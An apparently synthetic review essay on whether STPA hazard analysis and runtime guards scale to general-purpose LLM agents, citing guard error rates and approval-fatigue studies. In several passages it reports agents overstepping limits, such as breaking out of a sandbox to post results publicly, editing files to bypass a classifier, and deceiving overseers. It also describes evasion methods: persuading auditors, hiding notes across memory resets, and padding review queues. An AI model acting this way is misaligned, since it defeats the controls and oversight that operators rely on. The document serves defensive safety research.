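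*LEANGUARD* (2026) supports this explanation. Its guard uses a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without the guard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the guard refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

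*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls by checking each call as the model writes it. One rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. With the system, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed more tasks.

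A score of 100% means the agents complied with the rules as coded. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the coded rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, an agent could follow the coded rule and still send the refund to someone else's card.

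*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants that is the closest match to the calendar agent's data-flow rule. FlowSeal labels private records by source and checks every call that writes or shares something, so it could also catch a disclosure in a meeting's description. Across the tests, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. In one test with live Gmail and Notion connections, it leaked none, compared with 34.7% for another defence. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

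FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a text reveals a protected record. That model is harder to manipulate because it works outside the agent's conversation, but it can still be wrong. Other systems with verified rules have a similar weakness. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into verified checks on tool calls, notes that the earlier system VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model to fill in the code's inputs at every check.

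Hong and colleagues also tried automating the hazard analysis, using an STPA tool with GPT-5 to generate 5,138 candidate requirements for the medical-records agent. They sampled 205 of these, merged similar ones, sampled again and ended up with 38. Sampling was reasonable for a study of which requirements code can enforce, but a hospital could not rely on it, because a vital requirement that appeared only once in the list would have had only a 1-in-25 chance of being in the first sample. Reading all the candidates for this eight-tool agent, at five minutes each, would take about 430 hours.

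## Do the methods scale to general-purpose agents?

The calendar agent has three tools and one job. A coding agent often has a shell, a single tool that can run any command the computer accepts, along with a web browser and any other tools its user connects. Doshi and colleagues restrict their claims to narrow agents. But people already give much broader agents access to company code and cloud accounts, so it matters how much of the analysis still works for these agents.

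### The case for starting from losses

STPA has a clear advantage for an agent that can do almost anything, because it starts from losses, which are far fewer than the possible inputs or commands. A company can write the constraint "no confidential code leaves the company" without listing every email or shell command that might break it. STPA also covers people, such as a tired reviewer or a manager in a hurry.

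Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI (the most advanced models) in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The paper analyzes an LLM agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit a code repository and browse the web, and the company does not know whether to trust it. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. Software wipes the agent's memory, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

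The analysis starts with six losses and 18 hazards, but follows only one of each: the company loses intellectual property because the agent sends sensitive data outside. Mylius works out four loss scenarios:

- The developers detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research.
- A bug stops the memory reset from working, and nothing checks whether it worked.
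- The agent persuades the human auditor that malicious code is safe.
- The agent hides notes in files that it has permission to edit, and reads them after a memory reset.

The delayed shutdown shows what STPA adds. The monitoring works but the response fails, so a more accurate monitor would not help. The auditor is persuaded because the agent has a channel for arguing its case and the auditor is open to persuasion. The company could address either cause.

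Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. However, the study includes no unstructured analysis of the same system, and the published safety argument it builds on was only a sketch. The study also departs from Leveson and Thomas's rules. It defines the hazard as something the agent does, which excludes an employee sending the same data. It also lists the failed memory reset as an unsafe control action, although the command was correct and simply had no effect.

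Mylius gives no figure for the hours the analysis took, but cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is weak evidence of how much work it would take to analyse an AI agent. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers, since this analysis covered one threat in a published scenario. Analysts can save time by following up only the most serious losses, but they still need a detailed control structure.

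### When the tools keep changing

A detailed control structure is hard to draw for a general-purpose agent. Analysts using STPA ask the same questions about every control action, so the work grows with the number of actions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 20 control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At that rate, an agent connected to 50 services with ten tools each could have 8,000 loss scenarios.

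Even in that figure, "run a shell command" is one action. An analyst can write "the agent runs a command that deletes data the user needs", but this mostly restates the hazard. It may also be hard to tell from a command what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

The structure can also change while the agent is working, because a user may connect a new service or the agent may start other agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier approves a coding agent's actions in place of the user. When the main agent delegates a task to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier both when the task is delegated and when the helper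 returns its results. An analyst whose diagram showed only one agent would have had no reason to ask for either check.

The same product's classifier checks shell commands but not edits to files inside the project, because users can review and undo those edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested the agent on 128 maintenance requests, most of them ambiguous, such as cancelling "my stale job". When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the file that held the system's records instead. Of the 253 changes it attempted, 93 were edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those were unsafe. The test stored these records inside the project folder, which many real projects would not do.

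For general-purpose agents, STPA scales better as a way of stating what must not happen than as a way of preventing it. The constraint "the agent must not cancel other people's jobs" covers both routes, while a rule about the cancel command covers only one. But someone still has to enforce the constraint, most reliably by giving the agent an account that has no power over other people's jobs, which blocks both routes. Someone has to set such limits again for each new capability, and a limit that is too tight stops useful work.

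### Agents that reinterpret a rule

Ordinary software follows a written rule even when the rule is bad, but a language model may weigh the rule against other text it has read. thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI's description of such a case. The operator told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's general instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly.

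In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, or had taken a routine instruction as permission for something nobody had approved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. Collected incidents like these show that agents behave this way, but not how often.

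Behaviour also varies between agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with the same file of written rules, and most of the boundary violations and attempts came from one agent. A rule that works with one model may therefore fail with the next, just as Waymo's old rule became dangerous when the predictions changed.

Analysts should assume that a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, and rely for safety only on controls outside the model. Anthropic has added one such control, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. This control is also a learned classifier with a fixed response, so its error rates matter.

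### A thousand false alarms for ten harmful calls

Suppose a general-purpose agent makes 100,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. A guard flags 1% of the harmless calls and misses 5% of the harmful ones. On average it catches 9.5 harmful calls and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

Halving the miss rate would catch, on average, only another quarter of a harmful call, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 alarms. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. It does little harm if the guard blocks the call and the agent finds another way to do its work. But if every alarm goes to a person, that person has to review about 1,000 requests to find fewer than ten harmful calls.

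Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of harmful ones, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged. Together they flag 0.4% of ordinary calls but miss 17% of harmful ones. In the example above, adding the slower stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms but miss about one more harmful call. The slower stage is worth adding unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm, which it might be if the agent could delete a company's main database.

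The published error rates for this classifier vary enormously with the test:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real use by Anthropic's employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | No figure |
| Maintenance requests, only actions the classifier checked | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Maintenance requests, all changes | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

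The last two rows come from Ji and colleagues, who warn against comparing them directly with the 17%. Their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as the user's own jobs and a colleague's. The 17% is also uncertain, because with only 52 harmful actions the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. A team needs to know what its own users ask for before it puts a miss rate into a risk calculation.

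In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Training the classifier to recognise more dangerous commands would not fix these misses.

Giving the classifier more information may help. Anthropic later let it see, for example, whether a code repository is public. After this and other changes, its miss rate on invented attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In STPA's terms, the classifier had lacked feedback it needed.

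Wording the rules better can also help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that estimate how likely a tool call is to break each of 23 written rules. With one-sentence rules, one model, Jev 1.14, found 89.3% of the violations. Each rule raised a false alarm about 2.5% of the time, but because every action had to pass all 23, the model interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule does and does not cover, the same model found 98.2% of violations and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. On scenarios written later, it found 95.6% and interrupted 6.7%.

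Beno's company sells this kind of guard, and the tool calls were invented, but the improvement is large and came entirely from explaining the labels better. At a rate of 4.8%, the guard would interrupt about 4,800 of the 100,000 calls in the example. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the test data include harmless actions designed to look dangerous.

### Approval fatigue

Many systems refer uncertain cases to a person. Anthropic tested how well people do such checks by having 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. In each session, the software showed them one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

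The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Developers would probably be more careful with their own code than these testers were in a test environment. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

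Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one call in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it.

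Part of the problem is that some approval requests leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. STPA would treat this omission as missing feedback to the user. One requirement might be that every request to delete files lists the files and states whether the user can recover them. A team can test this as Anthropic did, by including a dangerous request among many routine ones.

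*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulated reviewer to study how many requests a reviewer should get. The reviewer is perfect up to a fixed number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. In one test, the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, and the agent proposed 125 actions, many of them hard to judge. When the guard referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of the actions. If the same reviewer got all the alarms in the base-rate example in one sitting, they would stop only about two of the 9.5 harmful calls the guard had flagged.

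An attacker could exploit this by having the agent propose 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. In simulation, this attack succeeds 40% of the time when the guard refers nearly all routine actions.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption about how reviewers tire. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, also only hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests add up. Anthropic's experiment supports this hypothesis, but teams should not use Turan's 64% as a target. They would have to measure how their own reviewers perform after 10, 50 and 200 requests.

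### Language models as hazard analysts

Few companies would pay people to write 8,000 loss scenarios by hand, so several research teams have tried using language models. Hong, Timperley and Kästner, in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 145 losses for 20 groups of people. They then listed 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with the model's help. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

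Some of the hazards were useful surprises, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", describe a missing remedy rather than a hazard. The study shows that a model can produce a long list quickly, but the researchers did not compare the list with an expert's, so the study cannot show which hazards the model missed.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA judged 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the loss scenarios to be correct and useful.

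The 98% seems too generous. The researchers had also given the model hazards from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The judges accepted all 22, so only 27 useful scenarios remain without them. These percentages also measure only precision, and a safety team needs to know how many real hazards the model missed.

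Only one of these comparisons addresses completeness directly. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a process in which engineers check a model's work at fixed points. On one limited manufacturing example, the process took less expert effort than traditional workshops and gave better results than an off-the-shelf model, but its hazard list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unknown.

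*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stops a model from skipping steps. For each command, ordinary code creates a blank entry for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. But the model also draws up the list of controllers and commands, and a command it leaves out gets no entries. In tests on three systems, including emergency braking, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183. No human experts analysed the same systems, so it is unclear how many of the extra entries were useful.

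Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as a report that goes out before anyone has fixed its errors, and a tampered system description that influences the analysis. From these they derived eight safeguards. When two strong models used the tool to analyse its own design, their combined results included all eight safeguards, while a weaker pair's included three.

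In an early run, the tool seemed to find more of these safeguards when it had stricter written principles to follow. The effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test under fixed settings, and in the main rerun the version with no principles found the most. They deserve credit for reporting this result, which shows how easily a team could mistake random variation in a model's output for a better method.

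Most of these results come from models that are now well behind the best, and current ones would probably miss less. But a person still has to check the output, and an engineer who has to accept or reject 1,159 hazards could tire, as Anthropic's testers seem to have. If the same model controls the agent and writes the analysis, it may also overlook the same danger in both roles.

### An experiment on scaling

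Researchers could test whether STPA scales by varying how much an agent can do and keeping everything else the same. They could build three versions of an agent in a simulated company, all using the same model, with the first given three tools, the second 30, and the third 300 and a shell. Teams would analyse each version for a fixed number of hours, some with a language model's help and some without, and hand in sealed lists of unsafe control actions with testable requirements. The agents would then do ordinary work, and halfway through, the researchers would connect tools that no team had seen.

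Blind judges would decide how many of the agents' harmful actions each team had foreseen, and they would need clear rules for what counts as harmful. In Turan's study, a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

Suppose a team foresees 80% of harmful actions with three tools and 60% with the shell. The researchers would need about 80 independent harmful actions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, that takes about 800,000 calls per version, which is practical in a simulation. Requests like those Ji and colleagues used would produce harmful actions faster, since more than half of the changes the agent attempted were unsafe. But the false-alarm rates from such a test would not apply to ordinary work.

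A vague entry such as "the agent does something harmful" would cover every harmful action, so the organisers should also turn each team's requirements into guards, rerun the tasks, and count the harmful actions, needless blocks and completed tasks. For comparison, they could run the tasks with a short list of forbidden effects that someone wrote in an hour.

If the STPA guards beat that list with three tools but not with the shell, the method does not scale, however many scenarios the teams produced. If the guards work well until the organisers connect the new tools, STPA is still usable for general-purpose agents, but someone has to update the analysis every time a user adds a tool.
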